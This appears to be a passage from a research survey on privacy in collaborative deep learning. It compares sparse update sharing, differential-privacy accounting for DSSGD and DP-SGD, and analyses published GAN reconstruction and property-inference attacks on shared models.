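The largest test of Sarfi and colleagues' method is the 72-billion-parameter language model described earlier. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report that each participant took 30 local steps and then sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, about 1.6%. In their tests, the finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. Meta's model scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 84.3% to 80.6%. The two models learned from different text, and Meta's from nearly twice as much, so the comparison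 can't isolate the effect of sparse sharing on accuracy. Still, a model can reach these scores when participants send less than 2% of each update and keep the rest for later.

Choosing entries at random lowers accuracy more than choosing them based on the data. In *FedSparQ* (2025), an image classifier reached only 71.8% accuracy when clients sent a random 10% of their entries, while selection that adapted to the data, with error feedback, kept accuracy close to that of full sharing. This matters for DSSGD because its version with added noise selects entries at random from those above a threshold.

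### Participants with different data

Sparse sharing costs more when participants hold different kinds of data. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *γ-FedHT*, trained a CNN with 235,690 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. There were ten clients, each with images from only two, three or five classes. Half of them took part in each round, and they used error feedback. The sparse methods sent about 0.3% as much data as full sharing:

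| Classes per client | Full sharing | Largest entries | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.75% | 57.57% | 64.51% |
| 3 | 72.42% | 64.88% | 72.30% |
| 5 | 75.36% | 70.33% | 74.58% |

Sending only the largest entries lowered accuracy by five points when each client had five classes and by eight when it had two. For a much simpler model that sorted pictures of clothing, accuracy fell by less than half a point, even with two classes per client and about 2% of the traffic.

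The adaptive threshold, Lu and colleagues' own method, avoids most of the accuracy loss. Each client sends every entry larger than a threshold that changes during training. They found that a fixed threshold fails when clients have different data and the learning rate falls over time, because the updates shrink and the clients nearly stop sending before the model has finished learning. DSSGD's random rule also has a fixed threshold, and its updates also shrink as the model improves, although its learning rate barely falls.

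The advantage of the adaptive threshold depended heavily on the share of entries sent. With ten clients, it beat sending the largest 1% by one to six points. With 100 clients that each had two or three classes, it beat sending the largest 0.1% by more than 35 points. Lu and colleagues interpret gaps this large as a sign that the model trained on the largest entries never converged.

Error feedback works less well in this setting. A client ignores its leftover while training and adds it to a later upload, so the gradients it computes are slightly out of date when the server applies them. The client may also use later uploads to send small, old leftovers when it has newer changes to send. *SA-PEF* (Redie, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) reduced the problem by having each client shift its starting point by most of the leftover before training. In one test, 100 clients held very different mixes of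 classes, a tenth of them took part in each round, and each sent 1% of its entries. Shifting by 60–90% of the leftover gave the fastest training and the best final accuracy, while plain error feedback was noticeably slower and less accurate.

Clients can also correct directly for the differences between their data. *Compressed Proximal Federated Learning for Non-Convex Composite Optimization on Heterogeneous Data* (2026) combines this correction with one for the entries clients don't send. Its method reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and 1% of entries sent, close to the result without compression. DSSGD has neither correction, so it would probably lose more accuracy than these methods at 1% on data this uneven.

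## Adding noise, and how the privacy budget is counted

The accuracy results so far come from participants who upload exact values. Sending fewer values may reduce what an observer can work out, but it sets no limit on how much. Shokri and Shmatikov also designed an optional version of DSSGD that uses random noise to set one. Each participant adds noise when it chooses which entries of its update to upload, and again to the values it sends. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives.

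### The guarantee

A random procedure f is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item and any set O of outputs,

Pr[f(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ O]

Suppose D contains one patient's scan and D′ contains another patient's scan in its place. With ε = 0.1, no output can be more than 1.11 times as likely under one dataset as under the other. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.72 times, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times. An observer who starts out thinking the two datasets equally likely can become at most 52% sure of the right one when ε is 0.1, 73% sure when it is 1 and 99.995% sure when it is 10. These limits hold whatever else the observer knows.

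The noise a procedure needs depends on its sensitivity, Δf, which is the most its result can change when one item changes. The number of diabetic patients at a clinic has a sensitivity of 1, because swapping one patient changes the count by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise in proportion to the sensitivity:

published result = f(D) + Lap(Δf/ε)

Lap(b) is a random number with an average size of b, equally likely to be positive or negative. Its probability density falls by a factor of e each time the distance from zero grows by b. Swapping one record moves the true result by at most Δf, which equals ε times b, so the probability of any published result changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the noise the clinic adds to its count would have an average size of 2.

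The guarantee weakens with every release. If the clinic published its count every week with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and cancel much of the noise. The values of ε add up, so ten releases at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 5. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, call ε a privacy budget because each step of an analysis uses up part of it.

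The definition leaves open what counts as one item. It can be a single training example, such as one image (record-level privacy), or all of one participant's data (participant-level privacy). If most of a clinic's patients smoke, record-level noise can hide whether any one patient is in the data, but the clinic's uploads may still show that it treats smokers, because leaving out one patient doesn't change that. Melis and colleagues point out that record-level privacy limits membership inference by definition but does not prevent property inference about a group of records. Shokri and Shmatikov aimed for record-level privacy.

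### The noisy scheme, line by line

Adding noise only to the uploaded values would not give this guarantee. Suppose a participant's change to parameter 7 exceeds the threshold τ only if a certain image is in its data. If the participant selected entries exactly, it would upload an entry for parameter 7 only when it had the image. Anyone who saw that entry would know the image was there, however noisy the value. The probability of the upload would be zero without the image and positive with it, which no finite ε allows. Shokri and Shmatikov therefore randomise the selection as well, using the sparse vector technique, which checks many numbers against a threshold and uses privacy budget only for those that pass.

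Let ε be a participant's budget for one epoch and c the most entries it may upload, which is θu times the number of parameters. Each upload gets an equal share, ε/c, which Shokri and Shmatikov call the budget per parameter. They spend 8/9 of the share on deciding whether to upload an entry and 1/9 on its value. After a local epoch, the participant does the following:

1. It draws threshold noise from Lap(2cΔf/ε₁), where ε₁ = 8ε/9.
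2. It picks a parameter at random.
3. It draws comparison noise from Lap(4cΔf/ε₁), which is twice as wide.
4. It truncates that parameter's change to the range from −γ to γ, drops the sign and adds the comparison noise. It then checks whether the result is at least τ plus the threshold noise.
5. If the check fails, it goes back to step 2 and keeps the same threshold noise.
6. If the check succeeds, it draws value noise from Lap(2cΔf/ε₂), where ε₂ = 2ε/9. It adds this to the parameter's change, truncates the sum and uploads it.
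7. It charges ε/c to its budget. If it has uploaded c entries it stops, and otherwise it goes back to step 1.

The fractions 8/9 and 2/9 add up to more than 1, but the 2 in the noise formula cancels the 2 in 2/9, so releasing the value uses only 1/9 of the budget.

Failed checks use no extra privacy budget because they all share one random threshold. Swapping one record can raise an entry by at most Δf, so every entry that failed before would still fail if the threshold were Δf higher. The threshold noise makes these two thresholds almost equally likely, and a single draw is enough for any number of failures. The fresh noise in step 6 is also necessary. Lyu and colleagues prove that publishing the same noisy number that was compared with the threshold can break the guarantee for every finite ε, because that number reveals that the threshold was lower.

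The scheme also needs a value for Δf, but the effect of one image on a whole epoch of training is hard to calculate, so Shokri and Shmatikov use the truncation limit instead. Truncation keeps each change between −γ and γ, so a change can move by at most 2γ, and they set Δf = 2γ. They call this an overestimate. Because truncation applies whatever the data, the bound holds even if all 600 of a participant's images are replaced. The same ε therefore applies at participant level, although they claim it only for single data points.

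This reasoning requires the participant to truncate each change before adding noise. Shokri and Shmatikov describe it that way, but their pseudocode, as in step 6, adds noise to the raw change and truncates only the sum. For example, with γ = 0.001 and a budget of 1 per parameter, a raw change might be 0.05 with one dataset and −0.05 with another. Following the pseudocode, the participant would upload +0.001 about 97% of the time with the first dataset and 3% with the second, a ratio of about 33. The budget for the value allows a ratio of only e^(1/9), or 1.12. Truncating both before and after adding the noise fixes the problem.

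Lyu and colleagues found that several published variants of the sparse vector technique were not private at all. The variant in the 2015 paper is private, but it uses more noise than necessary because it needlessly redraws the threshold noise after every upload, which forces that noise to grow with c. When they used this variant to find the 50 most frequent items in a large dataset, the items it chose were on average about 30% as frequent as the true top 50. The items chosen by their improved versions came within 5%. For cases like DSSGD, where all the candidates are known in advance, they recommend the exponential mechanism, which picks entries one at a time and makes larger entries exponentially more likely to be picked. The check in step 4 of DSSGD also gets twice the noise it needs, because the truncated change lies between 0 and γ once the participant drops the sign.

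### How much of an entry survives

Shokri and Shmatikov do not work out how large the noise is compared with the values it hides, but it follows from their formulas. With Δf = 2γ and a budget per parameter of 1, the value noise has a scale of

2c · 2γ / (2ε/9) = 18γ · (c/ε) = 18γ

No truncated change is larger than γ, so the noise is on average at least 18 times the size of the value. If the true change is +γ, the participant sends a positive number with probability

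1 − ½ · e^(−1/18) ≈ 0.527

The table shows the chance that an entry passes its check right after the participant draws new threshold noise, and the chance that a change of +γ is then sent with the right sign. A coin toss would get the sign right 50% of the time. The comparison noise has a scale of 9γ and the threshold noise has a scale of 4.5γ, while the threshold is 0.1γ in the experiments (τ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.001).

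| Budget per parameter | Scale of value noise | A change of 0 passes | A change of +γ passes | +γ keeps its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18γ | 49.6% | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| 10 | 1.8γ | 46.3% | 77.7% | 71.3% |
| 100 | 0.18γ | 20.1% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

At a privacy budget of 1, a parameter that did not change is almost as likely to be selected as one that changed by the maximum. A participant with a 10% upload rate therefore sends updates for a nearly random 10% of the network's parameters, with signs barely more accurate than guesses. At a budget of 100, both the selection and the signs are mostly right.

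### The total for an epoch

A budget of 1 per entry gives a weak guarantee for the whole upload, even though each entry looks very well hidden. The MNIST convolutional network has 105,506 parameters, so a 10% upload rate gives c = 10,550 entries. This makes ε about 10,550 per epoch, and 80 epochs would bring it to about 844,000. With ε = 10,550, the factor e^ε has 4,582 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit that high rules out almost nothing.

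If the participant instead limited ε to 1 for the epoch, each entry would get 1/10,550 of that budget. The noise added to each value would then have a scale of about 190, while the changes are no larger than 0.001.

The total privacy guarantee can be almost empty even when each entry is heavily noised, because many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose an observer wants to tell two candidate datasets apart, and each of the 10,550 uploaded changes would, before noise, be +γ with the first dataset and −γ with the second. With noise added, each sign is right only 52.7% of the time. But the observer can count the positive signs, and would expect about 5,560 with the first dataset and 4,990 with the second. Chance typically moves the count by only about 50, so the observer would guess wrong less than once in ten million tries.

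Swapping one image out of 600 would probably change the update far less than in the extreme case. If it moved every change by a hundredth of γ, the expected number of positive signs would shift by about three, which the observer could not distinguish from chance. Differential privacy has to cover the extreme case because the proof assumes nothing about the data or the training except the truncation limit. With a total of 10,550, the proof therefore cannot rule out that a participant's uploads leak a lot, but it does not show that they do.

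### What the noise did to accuracy

Shokri and Shmatikov tested the noisy scheme with their convolutional networks on MNIST and SVHN, using round robin exchange and the same numbers of participants and upload rates as before. They varied the budget per parameter from 0.001 to 100, and accuracy fell as the budget shrank. When many participants shared a large fraction of their updates, the noisy scheme still did better than standalone training. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) put the accuracy on SVHN at about 92% with a budget of more than 2 per parameter, compared with 81.82% for standalone training.

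Having many participants helps because their noise partly cancels out. Suppose 90 participants upload the same parameter at a budget of 1, and the true change is +γ for all of them. The sum of their uploads is positive about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for one upload.

Plotting the budget per parameter makes high upload rates look better than they are, because at the same point on the horizontal axis, a participant that uploads everything uses 1,000 times as much total budget as one that uploads 0.1%. Part of the advantage of sharing more therefore comes from using a larger total budget. A total budget of about 1,055 per epoch corresponds to 0.01 per parameter at a 100% upload rate, 0.1 at 10%, 1 at 1% and 10 at 0.1%. A fair comparison would use those four points, which lie far apart on the plot.

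### Objections to counting per parameter

The main criticism came from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), who objected in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that Shokri and Shmatikov calculated the privacy loss for each parameter instead of for the whole model. Using the whole-model measure, which they preferred, Abadi and colleagues put each participant's total loss on MNIST at more than "several thousand".

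Other researchers got even larger totals. Papernot and colleagues multiplied 2 by the 300,000 parameters of the SVHN network and got more than 600,000, which they said "guarantees no meaningful privacy". This assumes that participants upload every parameter; at a 10% upload rate, the total would be about 63,000 per epoch. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, list 369,200 for both MNIST and SVHN without showing the calculation, although the SVHN network is three times the size of the MNIST one. All of these totals are far too large to limit what an observer could learn.

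Shmatikov came to share this view. He, Melis and their colleagues wrote that the 2015 approach needs "extremely large values" of ε to produce an accurate model, and so gives little privacy protection.

Organisations that use differential privacy in practice choose much smaller values, although they don't agree on a limit. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists 2.64 for Google's daily reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic and 17.14 for a file from the 2020 US census. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a range of 6 to 43 for Apple's data collection and mentions a report that one of the inventors of differential privacy considered values as high as 14 pointless.

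### The case for the 2015 choice

Shokri and Shmatikov define ε as the budget for a whole epoch, divide it by c in the pseudocode and label the horizontal axis of their plots as the budget per parameter, so any reader can multiply that figure by c to get the total. The budget per parameter also fairly describes how much noise each entry gets, and the noise is what protects the data. Jayaraman and Evans point out that, in differential privacy generally, a better way of adding up the budget lowers the ε that researchers can report but does not change what an attacker sees.

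Simple addition also overstates the total. Later methods accept a tiny probability, δ, that the guarantee fails, and in return they give a smaller ε. One of them, zero-concentrated differential privacy, uses the formula

total ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)), where ρ = c · (ε/c)² / 2

With δ at one in 100,000, the 10,550 entries cost the following per epoch:

| Budget per parameter | Simple addition | Zero-concentrated |
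|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,550 | 5,768 |
| 0.1 | 1,055 | 102 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 5.5 |

Better accounting does little for a per-parameter budget of 1, but at 0.01 it brings the total down to a figure in line with those organisations use. However, when Hitaj and colleagues ran the scheme with the original code, the models did not learn at 0.01.

The strongest argument in favour of the 2015 scheme is that known attacks recover much less than a large ε allows. Jayaraman and Evans trained models with noisy gradients, then tried to infer which records were in the training data and their hidden attributes. They found a "huge gap" between the leakage that the guarantees permit and the leakage they could measure. They also cite earlier work in which noise with an ε of one billion stopped an attack on patterns that a model had memorised. Noise with a scale of 1.8γ on every entry could well defeat some attacks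 on DSSGD, however large the total ε is.

Accepting this argument means losing the main advantage of differential privacy, which is that it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Without a meaningful total privacy budget, noise has to be tested against attacks like any other defence. Jayaraman and Evans warn that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model leaks, since a better attack may find more. The noise in the 2015 scheme may have protected participants to some extent, but the formal guarantee gives almost no reason to believe that it did.

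### Clipping the whole gradient

Abadi and colleagues proposed the method now known as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). They assume that one organisation holds all the data and wants to publish the trained model safely. Each training step works like this:

1. Choose a random group of examples, giving each of the N examples the same probability q of being included.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
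3. Clip each gradient: if its length is more than a limit C, scale the whole gradient down until its length is C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected group size, qN, and take an ordinary gradient step.

The two examples in the toy model from the start had gradients (−12, −6), with length 13.4, and (0, −8), with length 8. Clipping them to length C = 4 gives (−3.58, −1.79) and (0, −4). Their sum is (−3.58, −5.79), and swapping one example can move it by a distance of at most 8. DSSGD truncates each entry separately, so the distance that the proof has to cover grows with the square root of the number of entries. With 10,550 entries that can each move by 2γ, that distance is 2γ × √10,550, or about 205γ.

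Because DP-SGD limits the length of the whole gradient, its privacy loss per step does not depend on the number of parameters. A network with 100 parameters and one with 100,000 get the same ε from the same σ. The larger network receives more noise in total, since noise is added to every parameter, but Abadi and colleagues found that adding hidden units did not lower accuracy.

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" also introduces the moments accountant, a tighter way to add up the privacy loss over thousands of steps. Random selection helps because any given example is missing from most steps. The accountant also tracks how the privacy loss is distributed over all possible noise values, instead of adding up the worst case for each step. When each step uses a random 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 1/100,000, the accountant gives ε = 1.26 after 100 epochs, compared with 9.34 for the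 best earlier method. After 400 epochs, it gives 2.55, compared with 24.22.

In 2016 this made single-digit budgets possible for small networks:

| Dataset | Without noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 90% | 95% | | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 80% | | 67% | 70% | 73% |

On CIFAR-10 they trained only the last layers with noise and took the earlier ones from a network trained on a similar public dataset.

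Comparing these budgets with the totals for DSSGD is not entirely fair. In DP-SGD, an organisation that has seen all the data adds noise once to the sum of hundreds of gradients. A DSSGD participant trusts nobody, so it has to add noise to its own contribution before it is combined with anyone else's, and this takes much more noise for the same ε. Later methods that protect whole participants face the same difficulty when there are few participants.

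Papernot and colleagues did not count the privacy budget by parameter. They split the private data among 250 "teacher" models, which vote on the labels of public images, and they add noise to the vote counts. A "student" model then learns from the public images and the winning labels. Only the votes use up the privacy budget, and the student needed 100 of them on MNIST and 1,000 on SVHN. It reached 98.00% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 2.04 and 90.66% on SVHN with ε = 8.19. They credit the noisy 2015 scheme with 92% on SVHN, but at a total ε of more than 600,000. Their method needs public images similar to the private ones and enough private data to train 250 models.

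Researchers soon adopted the new accounting. Jayaraman and Evans list seven deep learning studies that use the moments accountant, with budgets from 2 to 21.5. They were still sceptical of the field in 2019. In their own experiments, no setting they tested gave a meaningful guarantee without ruining the model's accuracy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* shows that choices of ε still varied widely in 2025, and questions whether any value above zero has a clear interpretation.

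## Reconstructing what a class looks like

Hitaj and colleagues attacked DSSGD in 2017 using source code that Shokri and Shmatikov had given them. Their attacker is an ordinary participant who wants to learn what a class looks like, such as another participant's face, without having any examples of it. The attacker works from the shared parameters that every participant downloads, so it never needs to see anyone's upload.

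### The shared model as a judge

The attack relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator G turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training looks for

min_G max_D Σ log D(x_i) + Σ log(1 − D(G(z_j)))

where the x_i are real images and the z_j are random inputs. D improves by scoring real images close to 1 and generated ones close to 0, and G improves by producing images that D scores close to 1. G never receives a real image. It learns only from D's score, and from how that score would change if each pixel changed. Hitaj and colleagues compare G to a police artist who has never seen the suspect and draws from a witness's feedback.

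A classifier trained on private images can take the place of the witness. Suppose the victim has images of 3s and 1s, and the attacker has only 1s. The participants agreed on the list of classes before training, so the attacker knows that 3s exist. Once the shared model is reasonably accurate, the attacker does the following at each of its turns:

1. It downloads the shared parameters and makes a copy of the model to use as D.
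2. It trains G to produce images that D classifies as 3s.
3. It generates a batch of these images and labels them as some class that the victim doesn't have.
4. It adds them to its own data, trains for an epoch and uploads its share of the update as usual.

The false label makes the shared model better at telling real 3s from fakes. After the attacker's upload, the model tends to put 3-like images in the false class, including some of the victim's real 3s. The victim's next epoch of training corrects those mistakes, which requires the model to distinguish real 3s from fakes more sharply. The attacker then downloads the improved model and trains G against it. The victim's images and the attacker's fakes supply the two sums in the formula, although neither side sends the other any images.

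Model inversion, an older attack, starts with an arbitrary image and changes the pixels directly, without a generator, to raise the score for the chosen class. Hitaj and colleagues tried it on a convolutional network trained on all of MNIST and got no clear digits, whereas a GAN trained alongside the same kind of network produced clear ones. Changing pixels directly can produce one of the many patterns that a network labels confidently but a person wouldn't recognize as anything.

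### Digits and faces

In the digit experiments, the victim had the 0s to 4s and the attacker had the 5s to 9s. They trained the 2015 convolutional network with an eleventh output for the attacker's fakes. The attacker obtained recognisable digits when the two participants exchanged the whole model, when they uploaded 10% and downloaded everything, and when they uploaded and downloaded 10%.

Hitaj and colleagues show each generated digit next to the most similar image in the victim's data. This makes the generated digits look more faithful than they may be. The victim held about 6,000 images of each digit, so almost any well-formed 3 would have a close match among them.

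None of these three settings used an upload rate below 10%, but a lower rate would probably not stop the attack on digits. The generator began to give good results once the shared model reached about 80% accuracy. In the 2015 experiments, a participant training alone on MNIST reached 93%, so any shared model worth joining would be well above 80%.

Faces were harder to reconstruct. The AT&T set has 400 grey photographs of 40 people, ten of each. When each side had photos of 20 people, the attacker got fairly good likenesses, but they were noisier at low upload rates. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the noise to the small dataset, on which a low upload rate makes the shared model much less accurate. Partial sharing did weaken the attack here, but it also made the model worse for everyone.

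A larger test had 41 participants. Forty each held photos of one person, while the attacker had no data and trained only on its generator's output, but it still reconstructed a victim's face. The participants exchanged the whole model, so the test shows that the attack can work in a larger group but not that it works there with partial sharing.

Hitaj and colleagues also ran the attack without the false labels, trying to recover images of the digits 0 and 3. They trained until the shared model was more than 97% accurate. The images were much clearer with the false labels, even after only 50 epochs per participant.

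The attacker's influence shrinks when the server averages uploads, as in federated averaging. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, tried the attack on AT&T faces with 20 clients. It produced nothing recognisable and made the shared model's accuracy swing so much that the other clients might have noticed. Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023), in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, had more success with digits. When every client took part in every round, the attack needed 20 rounds with ten clients and 393 with 100, and it failed with 200. It worked with 200 clients when only a tenth took part in each round. Their attacker also labelled the fakes as a real class it held, so it didn't need the extra output, which Wang and colleagues thought an ordinary client couldn't add.

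DSSGD dilutes the attacker's uploads less than averaging does, because the server adds each upload at full size. In round robin, the participant who follows the attacker starts from a model that contains everything the attacker sent. In a large group, other participants' uploads would still outnumber the attacker's, and Hitaj and colleagues tested at most 41 participants.

### The attack with noise

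Hitaj and colleagues then added the 2015 scheme's noise. With two participants, full downloads and a privacy budget of 100 or 10 per parameter, training took longer but the attacker still got recognisable digits and faces. With a budget of 0.01, both the attack and the training failed. They show no results between 10 and 0.01, and some setting in that thousandfold range might have hurt the attack more than the model.

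The privacy budgets under which the attack worked were also so loose that they formally guaranteed almost nothing. Hitaj and colleagues concede that ε was very large, but argue that this doesn't matter because the generator needs only an accurate model.

Hitaj and colleagues have a good reason to expect record-level noise to fail even at a sensible privacy budget. If a participant holds ten photos of Alice, removing one barely changes what the model learns about her face, so a model can satisfy record-level privacy and still produce her likeness. They say that their attack does not violate differential privacy, and that noise calibrated to protect all of a user's data would stop it. DSSGD's noise already covers all of a participant's data, but only at budgets too loose to help.

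### Does every useful model give its classes away?

Hitaj and colleagues conclude that collaborative deep learning is "fundamentally broken", which goes well beyond digits and faces. Their argument has three premises:

- A useful shared model separates the classes.
- Whatever separates a class from the others can guide a generator towards it.
- Every participant holds the shared model.

If all three are true, withholding entries or adding record-level noise cannot help. Either training succeeds and so does the attack, or both fail.

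A useful classifier has to separate its classes, but each participant need not hold the whole classifier. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (2020) considers face and speaker recognition in which each user has data for only one class, their own. The server sends each user the shared layers of the network and the final weights for their own class, and withholds the weights for the other classes because those are sensitive too. *FedFace* (2021) does the same for face recognition on phones. A participant who wants to reconstruct Alice's face therefore has no score for Alice to train a generator against. This works when each phone only has to recognise its owner, but it would not suit the 2015 scheme, where every participant is supposed to get a model that recognises all the classes.

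The claim about generators has good theoretical support. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, proved that a model's predictive power and its vulnerability to inversion go together, since both come from a strong link between features and labels. But accuracy alone does not determine how much an attacker can learn about a class. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, used a pretrained image generator to attack fully trained face classifiers. Against an ordinary classifier with 94.3% accuracy, the attack produced recognisable likenesses in 82% of attempts, as judged by a separate network. Against one trained with a privacy defence, which was slightly more accurate at 95.0%, it succeeded in only 39%.

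Some of that gap came from a weak attack. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's error measure and raised its learning rate tenfold, the two figures rose to 97% and 59%. The classifiers that leaked most were generally the hardest to fool with tiny changes to an image, probably because they rely on features that people can also see. A classifier that relies on other features can separate its classes while giving a generator less useful information.

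Variety within a class also matters. Huang and colleagues got poor results on CIFAR-10, where photos of cars, for example, differ much more from each other than handwritten 1s do. With such classes, a generator can produce images that the classifier assigns to the right class but that don't resemble any particular photo.

They also tested whether common defences stop the attack without ruining the model. Ten clients trained on MNIST with federated averaging, which reached 99.2% accuracy with no defence:

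| Change to each upload | Model accuracy | Recognisable digits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of entries removed | 99.0% | Yes |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 96.7% | Yes |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.2 | 93.8% | No |
| Clipping with a bound of 0.5 | 98.4% | Yes |
| Clipping with a bound of 0.1 | 97% | No |

As Hitaj and colleagues would predict, removing entries barely hurt the model and had no effect on the attack. Tight clipping, contrary to what they would predict, stopped this particular attack while the model stayed 97% accurate. Clipping limits how far a client can push the model, so it may have weakened the effect of the false labels while leaving most of the information about the class in place. An attacker who adapted to the clipping might do better, as Smith and colleagues' attackers did against other defences.

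### A class is not a training example

Melis and colleagues, including Shmatikov, accepted that the attack produces images of a class but denied, on three grounds, that this breaches anyone's privacy.

The images the attack generates are not training images. A generated 9 looks like the victim's 9s because it looks like 9s in general, and Melis and colleagues found no evidence that the attack can distinguish a training image from another member of the same class. They call an attack a privacy violation only if it reveals more about the training data than about the rest of the class.

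Shmatikov had made a broader version of this point before the GAN attack appeared, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), written with Shokri, Stronati and colleagues. They observed that if a model links people's appearance to a genetic disease, anyone can use that link to make inferences about people who were never in the data. Whoever trains the model cannot prevent this, because the link is true of the whole population. The paper therefore asks what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

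Later work on finished models supports the distinction. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, matched each reconstructed image to the nearest training image and found that even the most advanced attack left many training images without a match. They add that what a well-known disease typically looks like in an image is public knowledge, so reconstructing such an image may reveal nothing private.

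Melis and colleagues also object that the generated images resemble private data only if all members of the class look alike. That is true of handwritten digits and of photos of one person, the two kinds of data Hitaj and colleagues used in their attacks on collaborative training.

The remaining objection is that the attack requires one participant to own the whole class, and Melis and colleagues knew of no real system where one did. This requirement applies to learning about a particular participant, but not to producing images. In Huang and colleagues' ten-client test, the attack worked even though all nine honest clients had examples of the target digit, but the images could not be traced to any one client.

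A server can get around that condition if it sees each client's upload separately. Wang and colleagues had a server search for synthetic inputs that would produce the same update as a client's real data, then use them to steer a generator towards that client's data. In one test, several clients had photos of the same people, but only the victim's photos showed them wearing glasses, and the generated faces wore glasses. The clients sent their full updates, so the test does not show whether a server could do this with the partial updates that DSSGD participants upload.

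### A gender and a face

Whether the attack harms anyone depends on what the class contains. If the shared model sorts faces by gender, the class "female" includes half of humanity. Melis and colleagues got a generic woman's face from such a model, and it did not reveal whether any particular woman's photo was in the data. The face would have been much the same without any one participant, so nobody loses privacy this way by joining. The claim that collaborative learning is fundamentally broken does not hold for such a class.

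If each class is one person, the objections of Melis and colleagues are much weaker. The model has a score for Alice only because a participant supplied photos of her, and without that score the attacker would have no target. The attacker therefore learns something about Alice that it does not learn about people outside the data, which meets the test that Melis and colleagues set. The image is not one of her actual photos, but that matters little, since it is her face she would want to hide.

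One participant could plausibly hold all the examples of a class. *IPFed* (2024) describes this as the natural arrangement when devices train a model to recognise their users, because each device usually has one user. DSSGD would be a poor choice for that task even at a low upload rate, because as long as the shared model learns to recognise Alice, every other participant can download it and train a generator to produce images of her.

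## Inferring properties and membership from part of the updates

A generator trained against a gender classifier produces only a generic face, but the updates used to train the classifier can reveal much more about the training photos. Melis, Shmatikov and colleagues had one participant infer whether the people in another's photos wore glasses while both trained a model to recognise gender. They then tested whether sending only a tenth of each update, as DSSGD allows, would stop the attack.

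### Training a classifier on gradients

Every participant has the shared model, so an attacker can compute for itself what gradients photos with glasses produce and what gradients other photos produce. It needs some labelled photos of each kind. While training goes on as normal, it does the following:

1. It saves a copy of the shared model each time it downloads one.
2. It computes that model's gradient on a batch of its own photos with glasses and on a batch without, and labels the two gradients accordingly.
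3. After enough rounds, it trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart. In most of the tests this was a random forest, a set of 50 decision trees that vote.
4. It subtracts each saved model from the next one, then subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the other participants' combined update.
5. It runs the classifier on that update to get the probability that the batch behind it contained photos with glasses.

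Averaging these probabilities over many rounds gives a verdict on the victim's whole dataset.

The attack works because each gradient value in a layer is the activity of a unit in the layer below multiplied by the error of a unit above. The gradients therefore contain information about the unit activities, which depend on the photos. Those activities also reflect features of the photos that the task doesn't require. When Melis and colleagues plotted the activities inside a gender classifier, the photos clustered by race in the lower layers and by gender only in the higher layers.

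The attack's success was measured by AUC, the chance that a random batch with the property scores higher than a random batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. With two participants and a gender classifier, the attack had an AUC of 1.0 for sunglasses, 1.0 for whether the people were Black and 0.94 for ordinary glasses. These tests were easy in one respect, because half of the victim's batches contained only photos with the property and the other half contained none. When the batches were diluted so that only half the photos showed a particular person, AUC stayed above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. The attack's scores also rose when a person's photos entered the victim's data and fell when they left, so the attacker could follow changes over time.

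An active attacker can make the property easier to see. It adds a second output to its own copy of the model and trains that copy to predict both the main label and the property, minimising

(1 − α) · (error on the main task) + α · (error on the property)

It uploads the resulting changes, so the shared model also learns to separate photos with the property from the rest, and the victim's gradients then differ more sharply. In a two-participant test, AUC rose with α. (The paper's formula attaches α to the main task, but its results treat α = 0 as the passive attack.)

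### Sending a tenth of each update

For the test of partial sharing, two participants trained a model to tell positive from negative reviews. The data came from 1,412 reviews written by students, mostly in Belgium. The attacker tried to infer where the authors came from, whether they were men or women, and whether the reviews were truthful. These are the AUC scores at three levels of sharing:

| Property | 10% | 50% | 100% |
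|---|---|---|---|
| Author from Antwerp | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Author's gender | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Truthful or deceptive | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Withholding 90% of each update lowered the attacker's score by 0.03 to 0.09. For gender, the drop was smaller than the difference between two of the paper's full-sharing results on the same reviews, one of which was 0.98 after two epochs.

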